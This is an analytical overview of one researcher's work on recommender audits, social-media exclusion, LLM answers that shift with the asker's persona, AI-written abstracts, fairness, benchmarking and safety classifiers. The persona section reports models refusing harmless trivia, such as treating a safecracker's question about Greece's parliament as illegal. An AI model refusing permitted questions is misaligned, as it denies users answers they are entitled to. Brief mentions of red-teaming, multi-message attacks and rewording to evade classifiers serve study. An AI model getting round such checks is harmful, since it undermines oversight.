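In 2022 Akpinar also began studying how outsiders could examine a recommender system. With Liu Leqi, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Zachary Lipton, she presented a workshop paper at ICML, a large machine learning conference, on counterfactual metrics for auditing "black-box" recommenders, whose inner workings the auditor can't see. Counterfactual metrics measure what would have happened if something in the past had been different.

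Two years later, *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) set out a broader framework. Akpinar was at Amazon by then but did this research outside her job there. According to the paper, most audits only describe a system's current output, such as how varied or popular the recommended items are. These figures don't measure how much control users have, because that depends on what the system would do if they behaved differently. To define a causal metric, an auditor has to specify what to change, which outcome to observe and how to turn that outcome into a number.

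Sharma and colleagues used this method to define two measures of user control. Reachability is the maximum probability that a user will be recommended a particular item if they can change their own ratings however they like. Someone who has mostly watched horror films is stuck in a filter bubble if they can't get a documentary recommended, whatever ratings they give. Stability measures how little a user's recommendations change when other people alter their ratings, perhaps to manipulate the system. Earlier versions of reachability considered a single step. The new measures can follow a user's changes over several future steps, with the system responding each time, or estimate what would have happened if past ratings had been different.

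Reachability and stability can conflict. The researchers compared matrix factorisation, a standard method that predicts ratings by matching numerical profiles of users and items, with a recurrent neural network, which also accounts for the order in which a user rated things. Matrix factorisation gave users better reachability but less stability. The effect of randomness in recommendations on stability is less clear. The paper's introduction first reports that stability rises as randomness decreases, but its list of contributions then states that more randomness helps stability.

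Auditors can calculate the measures with or without access to a system's internals, which makes them more practical than many proposals. Still, reachability describes the most users could achieve if they knew exactly which ratings to give. Real users don't know this, so they could feel unable to control a system's recommendations even if it scores well.

### Visibility and belonging among researchers

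Akpinar's other paper on recommender systems from these years is partly philosophical. She wrote it, again outside her work at Amazon, with Sina Fazelpour of Northeastern University. Fazelpour had earlier been a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon, according to ACMI Lab, a machine learning group. The two posted the paper in 2024, and the philosophy journal *Synthese* published it in 2025.

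Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024) argue in *Authenticity and exclusion* that social media algorithms can contribute to the exclusion of minority scholars, even when everyone is equally interested in everyone's research. Philosophers have mostly traced this exclusion to prejudice and, more recently, to patterns in who associates with whom. In ordinary workplaces, colleagues from different backgrounds may not share tastes in music or television, but they still talk to each other about work. On social media, people often post about both from the same account. If majority users ignore a minority researcher's posts about music, an algorithm that learns from past interactions may stop showing them that person's research as well.

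They tested this in a simulation of 1,000 users, 20 percent of them in a minority. On average, both groups devote half their interest to professional topics. The other half goes mostly to a "mainstream" topic for the majority and to a "marginal" one for the minority. In the main version, users mostly follow members of their own group. In each of 10,000 steps, users may write a post and may read one recommended post by someone they follow. The recommendation algorithm is modeled on RealGraph, a component of Twitter's published recommendation code. It combines the reader's interest in the topic with an estimate of how closely reader and author are connected, based on shared contacts, similar interests and, above all, past interactions.

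On average, the algorithm recommended minority users' professional posts 72 percent as often as those of majority users, and the disadvantage grew over time. Although 45 percent of minority users' followers belonged to the majority, majority readers received only 15 percent of the recommendations for minority users' professional posts. Minority users wrote roughly half of all posts on the marginal topic, but 95 percent of the posts on that topic recommended to majority readers were by other majority users. In the paper's example, native-born academics would mostly read about immigration in posts by other native-born academics.

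Minority users who were more interested in the mainstream topic reached the majority more often, and those more interested in the marginal topic reached it less often. Akpinar and Fazelpour see this as an incentive to assimilate, but the correlations are weak, at 0.14 and −0.23, and the simulated users never change their behaviour in response. Their warning to universities against using social media attention in promotion decisions is more convincing, because even a modest bias in visibility would then affect careers.

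The algorithm may not be the main cause of the disadvantage. Akpinar and Fazelpour found that minority users also lose out under a random feed if people mostly follow their own group, though the disadvantage then doesn't grow. Other simulations also suggest that the network matters a great deal. Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024) stress in *Bias reduction in social networks through agent based simulations* how much the network's structure determines what a recommender can achieve. According to PPC Land's *Social media platform interventions fail to address core structural problems researchers find*, a simulated platform with no recommendation algorithm still developed echo chambers and a small influential elite.

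The paper's settings allow a rough calculation of how much the algorithm adds. A minority user has about 100 minority followers, who each follow about 180 accounts, and 80 majority followers, who each follow about 340. With a random feed, a minority user can expect 100/180 + 80/340, or 0.79, recommendations per round of reading, and a majority user can expect 320/340 + 20/180, or 1.05. A random feed would therefore already recommend minority users' posts only 75 percent as often as majority users' posts, compared with 72 percent under the algorithm, so the objection is largely right about total visibility.

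It is much weaker for visibility across groups. By the same calculation, a random feed would send about 30 percent of its recommendations of minority users' professional posts to majority readers, twice the share under the algorithm. On the marginal topic, about 20 percent of the posts that majority readers see would come from the minority, compared with 5 percent under the algorithm. The algorithm mainly changes who sees minority researchers' work, which supports the concern about exclusion better than the headline figure does.

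Akpinar and Fazelpour kept the network fixed to isolate the effect of the feed, but real platforms also recommend whom to follow. So earlier recommendations may have helped create the divided network that the sceptic takes as given.

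## Large language models at Amazon and Microsoft, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, the month after her doctorate ended, Akpinar joined Amazon Web Services in Seattle as a postdoctoral scientist in Responsible AI. Companies use this name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of their AI systems. She did research, organised weekly science meetings and mentored interns. She left in August 2025 to become a senior applied scientist at Microsoft in Redmond.

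In her September 2025 CV, Akpinar described her new job as research on email and calendar features for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In the March 2026 version, she adds that she developed benchmarks for AI planning tools before moving to AI safety and security in February, a post she lists as ongoing. Her homepage (Akpinar, 2024), last updated that December, still names Amazon.

Most of her research from these years concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

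### Answers that depend on who is asking

People often tell a chatbot about themselves before asking a question. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested whether what they say changes the facts in the answer. A good answer may be simpler for a child than for a professor, but the facts should be the same. Akpinar and Chia-Jung Lee contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Vanessa Murdock and Pietro Perona.

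The researchers took more than 4,000 questions from five public datasets and removed those whose answers might be a matter of opinion. They put a short description of the person asking before each question. Some descriptions fit the question, such as a trainee chronobiologist researching the pioneers of the field for a question about where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine. The researchers picked others at random from a public collection, so the same question might also be paired with an aspiring shipbroker.

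Six models answered the questions with and without these descriptions. The researchers also instructed the models to be objective, which helped considerably. Without the instruction, an unrelated description changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on short factual questions by 22 percent of its original level. With the instruction, the change was 0.3 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the instruction, on two of the datasets:

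| Model | Biomedical, no description | Biomedical, fitting description | Biomedical, unrelated description | Trivia, no description | Trivia, unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 87.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
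| Llama 4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Every model did worse on the biomedical questions when the description was unrelated, but most changes on the other datasets were small. Across the published results for all five datasets, unrelated descriptions led to about four fewer correct answers per hundred, and Claude Sonnet 3 accounted for just over half of that drop. The more advanced models varied less, so the average is a poor guide to newer ones.

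To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated description changed whether a model answered correctly. In 868 of them, the model replied that it didn't know something. In 206, it refused to answer on the grounds that the question was irrelevant to the person asking. When a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece), one model replied that it could not help with illegal activities. Another took on the role of the orthodontist who was asking and replied that it knew only about dentistry.

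Such refusals count as wrong answers, which probably explains why Claude Sonnet 3 scored 18 percent on biomedical questions with three possible answers, where random guessing would get about a third right. The counts are rough because an LLM did most of the sorting, supervised by one researcher.

Describing the asker's character or reading ability also affected accuracy. On short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy fell from 31.5 percent to 14.5 percent when the asker was described as credulous and to 16.0 percent when the asker was described as sceptical. Claude Sonnet 3 answered 40.8 percent of the biomedical questions correctly for askers described as advanced readers and 31.0 percent for those described as basic readers. If real users experience the same differences, this is a problem of fairness as well as reliability.

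The improvements from fitting descriptions are harder to interpret because the models wrote the descriptions themselves, and some contain clues. One description for the Aschoff question mentions German universities, which narrows down the answer.

### Can readers tell who wrote an abstract?

*LLM or Human?* is about how readers judge a text that an LLM may have written. Akpinar did this research at Amazon with Sandeep Avula, Lee, Brandon Dang, Kaza Razat and Murdock. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, accepted the paper for 2026.

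The researchers chose 150 machine learning papers from the three years before ChatGPT's release, so that people had almost certainly written the abstracts. A small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, then wrote a second version of each abstract from the full paper and made a third by editing the original. The 69 participants all had some training in statistics or computer science, and most had a doctorate or equivalent. Each participant rated one version of the abstract for each of three papers, and after each rating saw all three versions and picked a favourite. The researchers told about half of the participants how each abstract had been produced and asked the rest to guess.

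Participants guessed correctly in 35 of 98 cases, or 36 percent, when chance would give 33 percent. They recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts that the LLM had written alone, and mistook 20 for purely human work. One participant suspected an LLM because the writing seemed to be by a non-native speaker, but a human had written that abstract. Akpinar and her co-authors warn that such suspicions could harm honest authors.

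Overall, participants chose the edited version 45 percent of the time and each of the others 27 to 28 percent of the time. This preference came from participants who knew the authorship; they chose the edited version 55 percent of the time. Those who had to guess had no clear favourite, so the preference was probably due partly to the label.

Participants also rated their trust in each abstract on a scale from −2 to 2:

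| Version | Average trust, authorship unknown | Average trust, authorship known |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust, even in abstracts written entirely by the LLM, but the table doesn't support the latter claim. The two ratings for those abstracts, 0.51 and 0.54, are almost the same, although only 0.54 differs significantly from neutral. The increases for the other two versions are larger and more interesting, because many earlier studies found that disclosing AI use lowers trust.

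The researchers suggest that machine learning experts see disclosing LLM use as a sign of integrity. All the participants had used LLMs, and 39 percent belonged to a group that strongly favoured disclosure. Another 35 percent were enthusiastic about LLMs but tended to disagree that authors should always disclose using them. Readers outside the field might react differently.

### Fairer predictions and small samples

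LLMs can also make predictions about people from table rows rewritten as sentences, which is attractive when there are too few examples to train an ordinary model. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to make such predictions satisfy demographic parity, which here means that the model gives favourable predictions to equal shares of women and men. Akpinar was one of seven authors.

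Asking a model to be fair may not be enough. In the paper's example, a model told to treat both sexes equally still predicted high income for 23 percent of women and 35 percent of men. One of the four methods therefore feeds these results back to an LLM, which writes a new instruction, and repeats the process 100 times. Another varies how many examples with favourable outcomes the model sees before predicting. The other two adjust the numerical form of the prompt or ask the model to revise its own predictions.

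Cherepanova and colleagues report that the methods improved parity on four datasets while keeping performance high. But the researchers selected the best instructions by measuring parity on the test data, so these may work less well for new people. Parity also doesn't mean that the model has chosen the right women and men.

Small samples cause trouble in testing LLMs too. A benchmark may have thousands of questions but only ten on a particular medical condition. The score on those ten is unreliable, while a prediction based on the model's results in other topics may be biased. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combined the two with a statistical method called empirical Bayes. Pratik Patil and Mathew Monfort were the other authors. The formula is

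estimate = *w* × score on the topic + (1 − *w*) × prediction from other topics

*w* = *A* / (*A* + σ²)

σ² measures how much the topic's score could vary by chance, and *A* measures how far the predictions typically are from the truth. In an invented example, an LLM answers 9 of 10 questions on a topic correctly, but its results elsewhere predict 60 percent. If *A* is 0.01, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1/10, or 0.009, and *w* is 0.53, so the estimate is 76 percent. With 90 correct answers out of 100, σ² falls to 0.0009 and the estimate rises to 88 percent, because the score is more reliable with more questions.

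On multiple-choice benchmarks, the mean squared error of this method was on average 30 percent lower than that of the topic scores and 20 percent lower than that of the predictions. On one set of text-generation tasks with mostly large topics, however, the plain scores were slightly more precise. The method's 95 percent confidence intervals were about 20 percent narrower, but they contained the true value somewhat less than 95 percent of the time, though usually at least 90 percent.

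### Workshop, tutorial and keynote

In 2024 Akpinar presented a tutorial, *Responsible AI in the Generative Era*, with Alicia Sagae, Riccardo Fogliato, Mia Mayer and Michael Kearns at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to FAccT, they compared older problems such as bias with newer ones such as hallucination, in which a model generates fabricated information. Participants played a game in which they tried to get past a model's safeguards. They also assessed the risks of a system that writes product descriptions.

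In July 2024, she gave a keynote at SIGIR's *International Workshop on Algorithmic Bias in Search and Recommendation* in Washington. The talk drew on her research on recommender systems, including the limits of exposure rules. In the abstract, she wrote that recommender systems are powerful enough to sway public opinion.

In December 2024 she co-organised the NeurIPS workshop *Red Teaming GenAI* with Valeriia Cherepanova, Bo Li, Niv Cohen, Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang, Avital Shafran and James Zou. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The programme included talks on privacy leaks, on when attacks on language models matter, and on red teaming in government. One contributed paper showed that defences still failed against people who spread an attack over several messages.

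In the workshop's description, its eight organisers jointly warn of "risks to human safety" from generative AI and ask how to find them before a system causes harm. Akpinar's CV, her homepage and the descriptions of these events contain no personal statement on AI safety or on how dangerous AI might become, and her choice of research topics is not evidence of her views on either.

### When should an assistant offer to write?

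At Microsoft, Akpinar and seven co-authors studied AI writing assistance for email. An assistant that offers to draft every reply is a nuisance, so it has to predict when people want help. The study, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), compared people's explanations of their preferences with their actual choices.

The researchers used GPT-5 to write 16 scenarios about emails to a project manager. These covered every combination of urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, important or less important sender, and routine or unusual request. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the email they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The researchers used the resulting 750 comparisons to estimate a strength *s* for each scenario, using a model in which people choose scenario *i*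 over scenario *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

The effort of writing a reply had a correlation of 0.597 with these strengths, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when the participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. The researchers then tested three simple rules for predicting choices:

| Rule | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Weight on sender | Weight on type of request | Correct predictions |
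|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour rather than surveys. They suggest that urgent emails come to mind more easily and that wanting help to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting help to avoid effort.

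The direction of the result is plausible, but the paper overstates it. It describes a "complete preference inversion", although participants ranked effort a close second, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. The difference between the first and last rules is about 27 of the 750 choices. The weights in the last rule also come from correlations over all 750 comparisons, so testing it on the same comparisons favours it.

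Urgency may still matter in some cases despite the correlation of zero. In the scenarios, people wanted more help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was unusual. Opposite effects of this kind could cancel out on average, but the study was too small to show that they exist.

### Estimating the accuracy of safety classifiers

According to her CV, Akpinar is currently working on a framework for estimating how accurate safety classifiers are under distribution shift. A safety classifier is a model that flags harmful content, such as a request for help with a crime. Distribution shift occurs when the content a classifier processes in use differs from the data its developers tested it on.

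An invented example illustrates the problem, though not her method. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, both in testing and in real use. Only the prevalence of harmful messages, meaning their share of the total, changes:

| | Test data | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
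| Harmless messages flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 15% |
| Share of all messages classified correctly | 94% | 95% |

The classifier's overall accuracy rises slightly, but a company that blocks every flagged message now blocks more than five harmless messages for each harmful one.

To measure this directly, reviewers would have to read about 100 messages to find a single harmful one. A standard shortcut uses the share of messages that the classifier flags, which is 5.85 percent in real use:

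prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1 percent, which is correct. But the formula uses error rates from the test data. If new slang raises the false alarm rate to 5.5 percent without anyone noticing, the formula gives a prevalence of 1.6 percent. The company would then believe that 22 percent of flags are correct, when only 14 percent are.

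The mix of harmful content can also change. Suppose the classifier catches 96 percent of open threats and 60 percent of coded ones. It would catch 90 percent of all threats in test data where five in six are open, but only 78 percent in real use if half are open. Akpinar's CV mentions "taxonomy-based prevalence estimates", which presumably means estimating how common each category of content is, and "aggregate prediction signals", but doesn't explain how the framework combines the two.

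Other researchers are working on related problems. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests monitors that raise an alarm when the text sent to a safety classifier changes, for example because users paraphrase or mix languages. The alarm doesn't show how accurate the classifier still is. Among the shifts they detected for one classifier, the monitors took an average of 23.5 steps to raise an alarm when the text had changed over time and 36.5 steps when someone had altered it to deceive the classifier.

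*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests ways to estimate a model's accuracy on medical images. In one test on heart images, the researchers kept only cases from the two rarest classes. An estimate based on the model's confidence missed its true accuracy by 15.1 percentage points on average, while better methods came within about 3. Safety classifiers may be harder to assess, because people trying to get harmful messages through can reword them once they learn what the classifier blocks.
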